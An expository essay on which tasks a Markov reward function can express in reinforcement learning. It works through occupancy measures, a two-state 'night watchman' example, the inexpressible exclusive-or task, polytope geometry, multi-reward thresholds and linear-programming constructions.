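# Which tasks can a Markov reward function express?

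## Rewards, policies and what it means to express a task

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. At each step the agent observes the environment's state, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. It tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. The method has had successes in competitive games, robotics and autonomous driving. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* as a cornerstone of fine-tuning large language models.

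The reward is also how a designer gives the agent its task. The standard theory uses a Markov reward function, which depends only on the current step, not on earlier ones. This restriction makes learning much easier, but it limits which tasks a designer can express. A suitable Markov reward exists for some tasks but provably not for others. Following the proofs requires a few exact definitions and an example small enough to work out by hand.

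### Environments, policies and returns

An environment consists of a finite set of states $S$, a finite set of actions $A$, a start state $s_0$, a discount factor $\gamma$ (at least 0 and below 1) and transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$. Each transition probability is the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the environment is called a controlled Markov process. Adding a reward function makes it a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning.

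The reward function $R$ assigns a number to each step, which may depend on the state, the action and the next state, but not on anything earlier. A function that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent enters a room is Markov. One that gives a reward of 1 only for the first entry is Markov only if the state records whether the agent has been there before.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It is stationary if the choice depends only on the current state, and deterministic if it involves no randomness, so a stationary deterministic policy is a function from states to actions. The number of such functions, $|A|^{|S|}$, grows quickly, and four states and three actions already give 81.

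An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1$ and so on. The return of the trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.5$, a reward of 1 counts as 1 at the first step, 1/2 at the second and 1/4 at the third. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma) = 2$. Chen and colleagues call $1/(1-\gamma)$ the effective horizon because it reflects how far ahead rewards still matter.

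Transitions can be random, so one policy may lead to many trajectories. The start-state value $V^\pi(s_0)$ of a policy $\pi$ is its expected return from the start state. The goal of reinforcement learning is to find a policy that maximizes this value.

### The value of a policy as a dot product

There is a second way to write the start-state value, and most of the theory of what rewards can express rests on it. Write $p_t(s,a)$ for the probability that an agent following $\pi$ from the start state takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$. For each state and action, add up these probabilities over all steps, with step $t$ weighted by $\gamma^t$:

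$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = p_0(s,a) + \gamma\, p_1(s,a) + \gamma^2\, p_2(s,a) + \dots$$

This is the occupancy measure of the policy, the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. (Textbooks often multiply it by $1-\gamma$ so that the entries sum to 1. The unscaled form comes from Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, and its entries sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$.)

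Now take the start-state value. The expected reward at step $t$ is the sum, over all state–action pairs, of the probability of the pair at that step times its reward. So

$$V^\pi(s_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \sum_{s,a} p_t(s,a)\, R(s,a)$$

The rewards are bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1, so the order of the two sums does not matter. Summing over time first, and pulling $R(s,a)$ out because it does not change with time, gives

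$$V^\pi(s_0) = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a) = \rho_\pi \cdot R$$

With the state–action pairs listed in some order, the reward is a vector with one entry per pair, and the occupancy measure is another vector of the same length. A policy's value is the dot product of the two. If the reward also depends on the next state, one can replace it with its average over next states, $\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a) R(s,a,s')$, without changing the value of any policy.

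$R$ comes out of the sum over time only because the reward is Markov, meaning it does not change with the agent's history. The occupancy vector depends on the environment and the policy but not on the reward, and the designer controls only the reward vector. Requiring policy $\pi$ to beat policy $\pi'$ therefore becomes a linear inequality in $R$, $(\rho_\pi - \rho_{\pi'}) \cdot R > 0$. As *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, occupancies remove the recursive structure of the expected return, and dividing each entry of an occupancy by the total for its state recovers a policy.

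### Two states that alternate

An example environment has two states, $s_0$ and $s_1$, two actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and a discount factor of 0.5. Both actions move the agent from $s_0$ to $s_1$ and from $s_1$ back to $s_0$. The agent could be a night watchman who walks back and forth between two doors and at each one either checks the lock ($a_1$) or walks past ($a_2$).

The agent is in $s_0$ at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, with total discounted weight $1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + \dots = 4/3$. It is in $s_1$ at the odd steps, with weight $1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + \dots = 2/3$. The two weights add up to $1/(1 - 1/2) = 2$. There are four deterministic policies. The policy $\pi_{12}$ takes $a_1$ in $s_0$ and $a_2$ in $s_1$, and the others are named in the same way. Suppose the reward is 1 for $a_1$ and 0 for $a_2$ in both states. In the order $(s_0,a_1), (s_0,a_2), (s_1,a_1), (s_1,a_2)$, the reward vector is $(1,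 0, 1, 0)$.

| Policy | Occupancy vector | Start-state value |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{11}$ | (4/3, 0, 2/3, 0) | 2 |
| $\pi_{12}$ | (4/3, 0, 0, 2/3) | 4/3 |
| $\pi_{21}$ | (0, 4/3, 2/3, 0) | 2/3 |
| $\pi_{22}$ | (0, 4/3, 0, 2/3) | 0 |

The watchman who checks only the first door does better than the one who checks only the second, because he gets there earlier.

The values themselves mean little. Doubling every reward doubles every value, and adding 5 to every reward adds 10 to every value because each occupancy vector sums to 2, but neither change alters the ranking. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe rewards as a kind of syntax whose meaning is the preference over policies that they induce. Many rewards can have the same meaning, and a task is expressible if at least one reward has the meaning the designer intends.

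### What the task is and how the designer conveys it

Abel and colleagues make that idea precise with a thought experiment. Alice, a designer, has a task in mind, and Bob, a learning agent, maximizes whatever reward he receives. Alice has to decide what the task is and, separately, find a signal that leads Bob to do it. On their account, reward belongs to the second problem. If a task were simply a reward function, every task would be expressible by definition.

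The separation matters for Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximizing the expected cumulative sum of a scalar reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) examines this hypothesis. If Alice can state a task exactly but no reward conveys it to Bob, the hypothesis holds at best for goals that satisfy some further condition.

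A task is commonly defined, without reference to reward, as a goal to reach or a single optimal policy. Abel and colleagues argue that this leaves out too much. They use a small grid world from a standard textbook, with one goal cell and one fire cell, both of which end the episode. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" identifies the best behavior but does not rank the others. It does not place an agent that idles at the start above one that walks into the fire, a difference most designers would care about.

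*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* proposes three richer kinds of task. A reward function expresses (or realizes) a task in an environment when the start-state values or returns it produces satisfy every constraint the task imposes.

| Task | What the designer supplies | Constraint on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Set of acceptable policies | A non-empty set of deterministic policies; all others are unacceptable | Every acceptable policy has a higher start-state value than every unacceptable one; the stricter version also requires all acceptable policies to tie |
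| Policy ordering | A ranking of deterministic policies, possibly partial | Whenever the ranking puts one policy above another, or ties them, the start-state values do the same |
| Trajectory ordering | A ranking, possibly partial, of state–action sequences of length $N$ from the start state | Whenever the ranking puts one sequence above another, or ties them, the $N$-step returns do the same |

A policy ordering lets Alice rank policies by how good they are. She can name a few excellent ones, some good ones and some that Bob must avoid. Any policies she leaves out impose no constraint.

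A trajectory ordering ranks individual sequences of states and actions. The $N$-step return of a sequence is the discounted sum of its first $N$ rewards, with no expectation involved. With $N = 2$ the alternating environment has four sequences, and under the reward above their returns are 1.5 for $a_1$ then $a_1$, 1 for $a_1$ then $a_2$, 0.5 for $a_2$ then $a_1$, and 0 for $a_2$ twice. With $N = 3$ the agent visits $s_0$ twice, so a sequence may contain $a_1$ on the first visit and $a_2$ on the second. No stationary deterministic policy behaves like that, but a trajectory ordering can still rank the sequence. Abel and colleagues give the example of a designer who wants the agent to reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or failing that a subgoal within twenty. Such orderings can be very long, since even the two-state environment has $2^{30}$ sequences of thirty steps, about a billion.

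### Equally good, or only better than the rest

A reward function can express a set of acceptable policies under either of two criteria. The equal criterion requires every acceptable policy to be optimal and every other policy to have a strictly lower start-state value. The range criterion lets acceptable policies differ in value, as long as the worst of them has a higher start-state value than the best unacceptable policy. Any reward that meets the equal criterion also meets the range criterion, but Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks can be expressed only under the range criterion.

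For example, suppose the task in the alternating environment is "anything but $a_2$ everywhere", so that $\pi_{11}$, $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$ are acceptable and only $\pi_{22}$ is not. For the watchman, this means he must check at least one of the two locks on each round.

The range criterion is easy to meet. The reward in the first table already meets it, with values of 2, 4/3 and 2/3 for the acceptable policies and 0 for the unacceptable one.

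No reward function meets the equal criterion for this task. Suppose some reward makes the three acceptable policies tie. The policies $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{12}$ differ only in what they do in $s_1$, so their values differ by $\tfrac{2}{3}\,(R(s_1,a_1) - R(s_1,a_2))$. This difference must be zero for them to tie, so the two actions in $s_1$ must earn the same reward. The policies $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{21}$ differ only in $s_0$, so by the same reasoning the two actions in $s_0$ must earn the same reward. But then all four policies have the same value, and the unacceptable policy $\pi_{22}$ ties with the acceptable ones.

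This argument requires $\pi_{11}$, $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$ all to tie. Abel and colleagues' proof says that any reward which gives $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$ equal value also gives $\pi_{22}$ that value, but this does not follow from the tie between those two policies alone. For example, in the alternating environment, a reward of 1 for $a_1$ in $s_0$, 2 for $a_1$ in $s_1$ and 0 for $a_2$ in either state gives $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$ a value of 4/3 and $\pi_{22}$ a value of 0. The proposition still holds because $\pi_{11}$ must also tie with $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$, which forces $\pi_{22}$ to have the same value.

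Abel and colleagues describe the range criterion as requiring acceptable policies to be near-optimal, within some margin $\epsilon$ of the best value, and all other policies to fall outside that margin. The margin can be as wide as the task needs. In the example it has to be at least 4/3, and $\pi_{21}$ counts as near-optimal with only a third of the best value. A fully trained agent will also settle on $\pi_{11}$ and check both locks on every round, although the designer did not care which of the three acceptable policies it chose. A range reward therefore separates acceptable policies from unacceptable ones but does not preserve the designer's indifference among the acceptable ones. That loss is harmless if the designer only wants to avoid unacceptable policies, and the range criterion then seems more natural. A designer who wants the agent to stay free to pick any acceptable policy, perhaps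 because a second consideration will break the tie, needs the equal criterion.

Abel and colleagues treat the equal version as the canonical one because a policy ordering with just two tiers reproduces it. Abel and Ho, restating the same framework five years later, use the range version. Whether a task counts as expressible can therefore depend on which paper's definition is used. Some tasks are inexpressible under both definitions, including the exclusive-or task, which accepts only $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$.

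### What the framework assumes

These definitions assume that the environment is finite, so the reward and occupancy vectors have finitely many entries, and that the designer knows the environment completely.

The designer ranks only deterministic policies. The designer can still find a best policy this way, since some deterministic policy is always optimal, but the restriction excludes some tasks. For example, a designer may want a watchman who checks locks unpredictably. A policy that tosses a fair coin at each door has occupancy vector (2/3, 2/3, 1/3, 1/3), the average of the four vectors in the first table. Under any reward, its value is the average of their values, so it can never exceed all four.

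The discount factor is part of the environment, so the designer cannot adjust it, but it affects the ranking of policies as much as the reward does. Suppose $a_1$ earns a reward of 1 in $s_0$ and 1.5 in $s_1$, and $a_2$ earns 0 in both. At $\gamma = 0.5$, $\pi_{12}$ has value 4/3 and $\pi_{21}$ has value 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the values are about 5.3 and 7.1, so the ranking reverses. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) accordingly treats the reward and the discount as a pair that jointly ranks trajectories.

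Policies are compared only by their value from the start state. In the alternating environment with the original reward, $\pi_{12}$ has a higher value than $\pi_{21}$ from $s_0$, but the order reverses from $s_1$. Abel and colleagues note that allowing a random start state adds nothing new, because one can always add an extra start state from which every action leads to the desired mixture of states. Requiring acceptable policies to be better from every state is a different and harder condition, which Abel and colleagues leave aside for simplicity. They remark that many tasks that no reward can express under the start-state condition are also inexpressible under the harder one.

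Finally, the framework does not account for learning. Besides defining the task, a reward can help the agent find good behavior sooner, and two rewards that express exactly the same task may differ greatly in how much they help. For example, one reward function might give 1 only at the end of a long maze, while another also rewards each step of progress. Both can make the same policy optimal, but an agent that explores at random may take a very long time to receive any reward from the first.

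## Tasks that no Markov reward can express

In the alternating environment, the exclusive-or task accepts only $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$, the two policies that take each action in exactly one state. A designer might want this from the watchman if he has time to check only one lock per round. He should always check the same door and always walk past the other, and she does not mind which door he picks. Both acceptable policies are easy to carry out, yet no Markov reward separates them from the other two. Abel and colleagues use this example to prove their main negative result, that for each of the three task types (sets of acceptable policies, policy orderings and trajectory orderings), there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward expresses.

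### Why the exclusive-or task fails

Add the occupancy vectors of the two acceptable policies, then those of the two unacceptable ones:

$$\rho_{12} + \rho_{21} = (4/3,\ 4/3,\ 2/3,\ 2/3) = \rho_{11} + \rho_{22}$$

Taking the dot product with the reward vector turns occupancies into values, so for every Markov reward

$$V^{\pi_{12}}(s_0) + V^{\pi_{21}}(s_0) = V^{\pi_{11}}(s_0) + V^{\pi_{22}}(s_0)$$

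If both acceptable policies had a higher value than both unacceptable ones, the left side would exceed the right. This rules out the range criterion, and therefore the stricter equal criterion.

The designer wants the watchman to check the second lock if he skipped the first and to skip it if he checked the first. A Markov reward assigns one number to checking the second lock and one to skipping it, regardless of what he did at the first, so it cannot favor checking in one case and skipping in the other.

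The same example also gives a policy ordering that no Markov reward can express, because a ranking with two tiers can reproduce a set of acceptable policies. Two comparisons are enough to rule out a Markov reward. Suppose the designer ranks $\pi_{12}$ above $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{21}$ above $\pi_{22}$, and has no view on anything else. A reward that expressed this ranking would have to satisfy two inequalities, and adding them again contradicts the equation between the sums.

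In this environment, a Markov reward can produce 8 of the 24 strict rankings of the four policies. Let $x = \tfrac{4}{3}(R(s_0,a_1) - R(s_0,a_2))$ and $y = \tfrac{2}{3}(R(s_1,a_1) - R(s_1,a_2))$. After subtracting a shared constant, the values of $\pi_{11}$, $\pi_{12}$, $\pi_{21}$ and $\pi_{22}$ are $x+y$, $x$, $y$ and 0. Their strict order depends only on the signs of $x$ and $y$ and on which has the larger absolute value, which gives 8 possible rankings. Abel and colleagues remark that a reward is unlikely to place two nearly identical policies at opposite ends of a ranking. Here it cannot, because the best and worst policies differ in both states in all 8 rankings.

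The computation for trajectories is almost the same. With $N = 2$, a sequence consists of one action in $s_0$ and one in $s_1$. The designer ranks the two sequences with different actions above the two with equal actions. The returns of the good sequences sum to

$$R(s_0,a_1) + \gamma R(s_1,a_2) + R(s_0,a_2) + \gamma R(s_1,a_1)$$

and the returns of the bad sequences sum to the same four terms in a different order.

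In longer sequences, the choices at a single door can be enough to make a task inexpressible. With $N = 3$, the designer may want the watchman to check the first door on exactly one of his two visits. With the middle action held fixed, "check, then skip" must beat "check, then check", which requires $R(s_0,a_2) > R(s_0,a_1)$. It must also beat "skip, then skip", which requires $R(s_0,a_1) > R(s_0,a_2)$.

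### Other transitions and other discounts

The two sums are equal because the watchman alternates between doors whatever he does. If his actions affected where he went next, the sums would generally differ. One might hope that a designer could express the exclusive-or task by choosing the transition probabilities or the discount factor as well as the reward.

Abel and colleagues state in Proposition 4.2 that neither freedom helps, but they give little argument for it. Steps they use elsewhere in the paper to justify an algorithm can complete the argument, which needs two standard facts. First, some deterministic policy is optimal from every state, and any policy that combines the actions of such policies is also optimal from every state. Second, by the policy-improvement theorem, if a policy is suboptimal from at least one state, there is a state where changing its action makes the policy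 better from that state and no worse from any other.

Now suppose that some reward, with any transitions and any discount factor, gives $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$ higher start-state values than $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{22}$.

1. A policy that is optimal from every state has the highest start-state value, so it must be acceptable. Say it is $\pi_{12}$; the other case is identical.
2. If $\pi_{21}$ were not optimal from every state, changing one of its actions would give a policy at least as good from the start. But one change turns $\pi_{21}$ into $\pi_{11}$ or $\pi_{22}$, and both are supposed to be worse. So $\pi_{21}$ is optimal from every state too.
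3. Both actions are then optimal in both states, which makes $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{22}$ optimal as well. This contradicts the assumption.

Abel and colleagues describe each improving step as a strict improvement. The value strictly increases in the state where the action changes, but the start-state value may stay the same. This is enough because a reward fails to express the task if an unacceptable policy even ties with an acceptable one. The argument also holds when the designer chooses both the transitions and the discount, whereas the proposition allows a choice of only one. The two-step trajectory version needs no further argument, because the returns do not involve transition probabilities and the sums agree for every $\gamma$.

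The same argument works with more than two states, for any set of two or more acceptable policies in which no two differ by a single change. A single change that improved a member would produce a better policy outside the set, so every member has to be optimal from every state. Mixtures that lie outside the set are then optimal too.

### Which environments have an inexpressible task

Theorem 4.1 of *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* states that, for each kind of task, there is at least one pair of environment and task for which no Markov reward can express the task. In an informal restatement, Abel and Ho make the stronger claim that every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward can express.

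As written, that claim is false. In an environment with a single state, a policy is just a choice of action, so a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the others can express any set of acceptable policies. An environment with only one action is also a counterexample, since it has only one policy.

The stronger claim holds for every finite environment with at least two states and two actions. One can take any two policies that differ in exactly two states and accept only those. They are more than a single change apart, so the argument above applies. Abel and colleagues wrote that such examples likely exist for any sets of states and actions larger than one.

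Some of these failures are uninteresting, though. In an example from Abel and colleagues, the agent never reaches $s_1$ from the start state, and the designer accepts only $\pi_{21}$. The policies $\pi_{21}$ and $\pi_{22}$ differ only in $s_1$, so they have the same occupancy vector and the same value under every reward. No reward can therefore express the task, but the agent behaves the same way under both policies.

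Some environments with two states and two actions have no inexpressible tasks once such cases are left out. Suppose the watchman's first choice is permanent, so $a_2$ keeps him at the first door forever and $a_1$ moves him to the second door for good. Then $\pi_{21}$ and $\pi_{22}$ behave identically, which leaves three distinct behaviors. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $R(s_0,a_1)$ set to 0, staying has value $2R(s_0,a_2)$, moving and then checking has value $R(s_1,a_1)$, and moving and then walking past has value $R(s_1,a_2)$. Each value depends on a different reward, so the designer can rank the three behaviors however she wants. The only inexpressible rankings and sets in this environment are those that treat $\pi_{21}$ and $\pi_{22}$ differently.

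### Always moving in the same direction

In a more natural example from Abel and colleagues, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever that is. The state is the agent's position, and the four acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. Abel and colleagues assert without proof that no Markov reward puts these four above all others. Skalse and Abate (2024) give a short reason in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. If two policies are optimal, any policy that mixes their actions must also be optimal.

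The claim is correct under both the equal and the range criteria. Any two of the four policies differ in every cell, so on any grid with at least two cells, no two policies differ in only one cell.

How bad the failure is depends on where the agent starts and whether its moves are reliable. Suppose it always starts in the same cell and every move succeeds. An agent on a straight path can then reach a cell to the right of the start in the same row only by moving right, so its position determines its direction. The designer can give a reward of 0 to every action in the start cell, to "right" in the cells to its right, to "up" in the cells above it and so on, and a reward of −1 to every other action. An agent that moves in a straight line then gets no penalty, while an agent that turns is penalized. The reward still fails to express the task as stated, but only because it ties "always right"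 with policies that would turn in some cell they never enter.

If the agent may start in any cell, every cell lies on a straight path in each of the four directions. A reward that makes all four straight-line policies optimal therefore makes all four actions optimal in every cell, so an agent that turns at every step does as well as one that never turns. No choice of reward values can fix this, because the reward does not depend on the direction of the previous move.

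### Policies as corners of a polytope

The examples have a common geometric explanation. Consider the occupancy vectors of all stationary policies, including randomized ones. They are exactly the vectors with no negative entries that satisfy one equation for each state $s'$:

$$\sum_a \rho(s',a) = \mathbf{1}[s' = s_0] + \gamma \sum_{s,a} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \rho(s,a)$$

The left side is the discounted number of visits to $s'$. The right side is 1 if the agent starts there, plus the discounted number of arrivals. Linear equations and inequalities like these, and the fact that the entries sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, describe a polytope, the higher-dimensional version of a polygon. Its corners are the occupancy vectors of deterministic policies.

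In the alternating environment, the equations fix the total weight of $s_0$ at 4/3 and that of $s_1$ at 2/3. This leaves two free numbers, the weight of $a_1$ in each state, so the polytope is a rectangle with sides in the ratio two to one. Its four corners are the four deterministic policies. Policies that differ in one state are at adjacent corners, and $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$ are diagonally opposite.

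The value of a policy is how far its occupancy vector lies in the direction of the reward vector. The points that lie farthest in that direction always form a face of the polytope, which in the rectangle is a corner, an edge or the whole rectangle. Every face is also the optimal set for some reward. So a Markov reward can make a set of deterministic policies optimal, and no other deterministic policies, if and only if the set consists of all the deterministic policies at the corners of one face.

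The range criterion asks for less. The designer only needs a straight line, or in higher dimensions a flat hyperplane, with the acceptable corners on one side and the unacceptable ones on the other. The rectangle has 15 non-empty sets of corners:

| Acceptable policies | Number of such sets | Can they tie as the only optimal policies? | Can they all beat the rest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy | 4 | Yes | Yes |
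| Two neighbors (an edge) | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Two opposites (a diagonal) | 2 | No | No |
| Three policies | 4 | No | Yes |
| All four | 1 | Yes | Yes |

A Markov reward can express 9 of the 15 sets under the equal criterion and 13 under the range criterion. The earlier task of the watchman who must check at least one lock is one of the four sets of three policies.

Skalse and Abate get the same count in a different way. They show that a set of policies is the optimal set for some reward if and only if one can choose a non-empty list of allowed actions for each state so that the set contains exactly the policies that follow the lists. Given such lists, a reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for all others makes exactly these policies optimal. Conversely, all optimal policies for a reward achieve the same optimal values, and these values determine which actions are optimal in each state.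 With two actions, each state has three possible lists, so two states give $3 \times 3 = 9$ sets.

The fraction of policy sets that a reward can express shrinks rapidly as states are added. With four states and three actions, there are $7^4 = 2401$ ways to choose a non-empty list of optimal actions for each state, but the 81 deterministic policies have about $2.4 \times 10^{24}$ non-empty subsets. A subset picked at random has essentially no chance of being exactly the optimal set under any reward. Designers don't pick tasks at random, so this comparison is little guide to the sets they care about, but it does show how much structure the equal criterion requires.

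The condition assumes that every policy visits every state. In the environment where the watchman's first choice is permanent, a reward can make staying tie with moving and checking, while moving and walking past does worse. Listing the allowed actions separately for each state cannot describe the resulting set of optimal policies, because $a_2$ at the second door is allowed only if the watchman never gets there.

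### One policy can always be optimal

Every corner of a polytope is a face, so for any stationary deterministic policy there is a Markov reward that makes it optimal. The construction above, with a single allowed action per state, gives a reward of 0 for the action that the policy takes and −1 for every other action. The policy then has value 0, and every other policy has a negative value unless it differs only in states that the agent never visits. Skalse and Abate therefore call the question "rather trivial" if a task is just a desired policy.

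The result is much weaker than it sounds, because to write down this reward the designer has to know the right action in every state, and a designer who knows that has little need for reinforcement learning. The reward also ranks all other policies by their discounted number of departures, regardless of how much harm each departure does. In the grid with a fire cell, an agent that wanders harmlessly for a long time can score below one that follows the right path and steps into the fire at the end. Skalse and Abate prefer to define tasks as policy orderings for a related reason. In complex environments such as robotics, a learner rarely finds an optimal policy, so the reward needs to rank the imperfect policies that the learner will produce.

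The guarantee covers only deterministic stationary policies. The coin-tossing watchman's policy is at the center of the rectangle, so any reward that makes it optimal also makes every policy in the rectangle optimal. Skalse and Abate give the example of rock-paper-scissors, where no Markov reward makes playing each move with equal probability the only optimal policy.

### Several rewards with thresholds

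When no single Markov reward can separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones, several rewards together might. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, works out when this is possible. The designer supplies finite lists of acceptable and unacceptable policies, which may be randomized, and can leave other policies unlisted. There are $d$ Markov rewards, each with a minimum value $c_i$. A policy is feasible if its start-state value under each reward $i$ is at least $c_i$. The rewards express the task if every acceptable policy is feasible and no unacceptable one is.

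Miura's conditions use convex hulls. The convex hull of a set of points contains all their weighted averages, so the hull of two points is the segment between them and the hull of three is a triangle.

- **One reward and one threshold** suffice if and only if the hull of the acceptable occupancy vectors and the hull of the unacceptable ones do not meet.
- **Some number of rewards and thresholds** suffices if and only if no unacceptable occupancy vector lies in the hull of the acceptable ones. The number never has to exceed the number of unacceptable policies.

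The exclusive-or task fails the condition for one reward because the two hulls are the diagonals of the rectangle, which cross at the center. They cross there because of the earlier equation between the sums, since two pairs of points with equal sums have the same midpoint. The task meets the condition for several rewards because neither unacceptable corner lies on the diagonal between the acceptable ones.

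Two rewards are enough to express this task if each has a minimum value. The first gives 1 for walking past a door and 0 for checking it, and its value must be at least 1/2. The second gives −1 for walking past and 0 for checking, and its value must be at least −3/2. The discounted number of doors that the watchman walks past is 0 for $\pi_{11}$, 2/3 for $\pi_{12}$, 4/3 for $\pi_{21}$ and 2 for $\pi_{22}$, so the thresholds keep the two middle policies and exclude the others. In the rectangle, the two thresholds leave a diagonal strip. Miura's version uses a discount factor of 0.9 and bounds of 2 and 8 on the same count.

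Miura also proves that thresholds always work for deterministic policies, as long as the task treats policies with the same occupancy vector alike. The occupancy vector of a deterministic policy is a corner of the polytope, so it is never a weighted average of other points in the polytope. For each unacceptable policy, some cut therefore removes it and leaves all the acceptable ones.

Miura notes in a footnote that the condition for a single reward corresponds to the range criterion. The hull of each set of three policies in the table is a triangle that does not contain the fourth corner, so one threshold is enough for each set.

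Thresholds also have a weakness, because the feasible region includes every weighted average of feasible policies. The coin-tossing watchman is at the center of the rectangle, inside the strip, so he satisfies both thresholds. But he checks both locks on a quarter of his rounds and neither on another quarter, which is what the designer wanted to prevent. Adding him to the list of unacceptable policies does not help, because his occupancy vector lies in the hull of the acceptable ones, and by Miura's condition no number of Markov rewards with thresholds can then exclude him. A designer who uses this method also has to restrict the agent to deterministic policies, or accept that it will sometimes meet the thresholds only on average.

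### Is the reward at fault, or the task?

Bowling and colleagues, two of whom helped prove the original result, argue that both kinds of counterexample depend on preferences that a sensible account of goals would exclude or reformulate. They define a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and derive preferences between policies from it. The designer prefers one policy to another if, from some time on, she always prefers the distribution over histories that the first policy produces.

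The unreachable-state example conflicts with this starting point. The policies $\pi_{21}$ and $\pi_{22}$ produce identical histories, so a designer whose preferences concern what happens must be indifferent between them. This part of the reply is convincing, and Miura excludes the same cases before stating any results. A designer might still care how the agent would behave if something pushed it into $s_1$, but then the environment should include the chance of being pushed there. Once the agent has some probability of starting in $s_1$, a reward of 1 for $a_2$ in $s_0$ and for $a_1$ in $s_1$ makes $\pi_{21}$ the only optimal policy.

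For the exclusive-or task, Bowling and colleagues point to a different condition. They prove that a preference over histories has a Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, exactly when it satisfies five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected-utility theory, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The fifth, temporal $\gamma$-indifference, concerns what happens when the same first step $t$ precedes two different continuations $A$ and $B$. In terms of the utility $u$ that the first four axioms guarantee, it requires

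$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\bigl(u(A) - u(B)\bigr)$$

where $t \cdot A$ means $t$ followed by $A$, and $\gamma(t)$ is between 0 and 1. A first step may shrink the difference between two continuations but may not reverse it.

In the exclusive-or task, the designer's preference at the second door reverses depending on what the watchman did at the first. Let $A$ be walking past the second door and $B$ be checking it. If he checked the first lock, she prefers $A$, so $u(A)$ must exceed $u(B)$. If he walked past the first door, she prefers $B$, so $u(B)$ must exceed $u(A)$. These two requirements contradict each other. The published argument uses only the case in which he checks the first lock, which produces no contradiction by itself, since a designer who always prefers $A$ satisfies the axiom.

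This diagnosis is accurate, but it does not show that the exclusive-or task is unreasonable. The five axioms are necessary and sufficient for a Markov reward to exist, so any preference over histories that lacks one breaks at least one axiom. The question is whether rationality requires the broken axiom. A designer could assign utility 1 to two-step histories with exactly one check and 0 to the others, and rank distributions over histories by expected utility. Her preferences would satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and break only the fifth, which makes the reward computable from the latest step. Bowling and colleagues note that the first four axioms guarantee a reward that may depend on the whole history.

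Their more practical point is that the failure depends on the choice of state. They cite follow-up work by Abel and others in which a simple procedure for constructing states resolves the exclusive-or example. Once the state records whether the watchman checked the first lock, the reward is Markov again. Abel and colleagues anticipated this objection in their original paper, where they assume the states and actions are already fixed and ask what a designer can do with a reward alone.

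Both positions are correct under their own assumptions. A designer who builds the environment herself can add the missing bit of memory, and for her the exclusive-or task is a sign that she left something out of the state. Often, however, the state comes from a simulator or sensors that the designer did not choose, and then no Markov reward can express the task. The reply by Bowling and colleagues does not contradict the original theorem, which concerns a fixed state space.

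## Algorithms that build a reward when one exists

A short calculation shows that no Markov reward expresses the exclusive-or task, but a designer with forty states and a long list of acceptable policies needs an algorithm. Abel and colleagues give one for each of their three task types. Each algorithm takes the environment and the task, and returns either a Markov reward that expresses the task or the answer that none exists.

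In all three, each requirement that one policy or trajectory beat another becomes a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. A linear program, which maximizes a linear quantity subject to linear equalities and inequalities, can handle thousands of these inequalities at once.

### The program for a set of acceptable policies

The published pseudocode covers the equal criterion, under which the acceptable policies must tie as the only optimal ones.

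1. Form the fringe, which contains every unacceptable policy that differs from some acceptable policy in exactly one state.
2. Compute the occupancy vector of every acceptable policy and every fringe policy. For each policy this means solving $|S|$ linear equations, one per state, that balance visits against arrivals.
3. Pick one acceptable policy $g$ as a reference. For every other acceptable policy $g'$, write the equality $\rho_{g'} \cdot R = \rho_g \cdot R$.
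4. For every fringe policy $f$, write the inequality $\rho_f \cdot R + \epsilon \le \rho_g \cdot R$, with the same margin $\epsilon$ each time.
5. Choose $R$ and $\epsilon$ to make $\epsilon$ as large as possible. If the largest $\epsilon$ is positive, return $R$. Otherwise report that no reward exists.

The margin $\epsilon$ is necessary because a linear program cannot impose strict inequalities. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all the constraints with $\epsilon = 0$, so the program always has a solution. The remaining step is to check whether some reward satisfies them with $\epsilon > 0$.

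For the range criterion, the designer drops the equalities and requires every acceptable policy to have a higher value than every fringe policy. An extra variable $c$ avoids the need for a separate constraint for each pair. Each acceptable policy must have a value of at least $c$ and each fringe policy a value of at most $c - \epsilon$, so the number of constraints is the sum of the two lists' lengths instead of their product.

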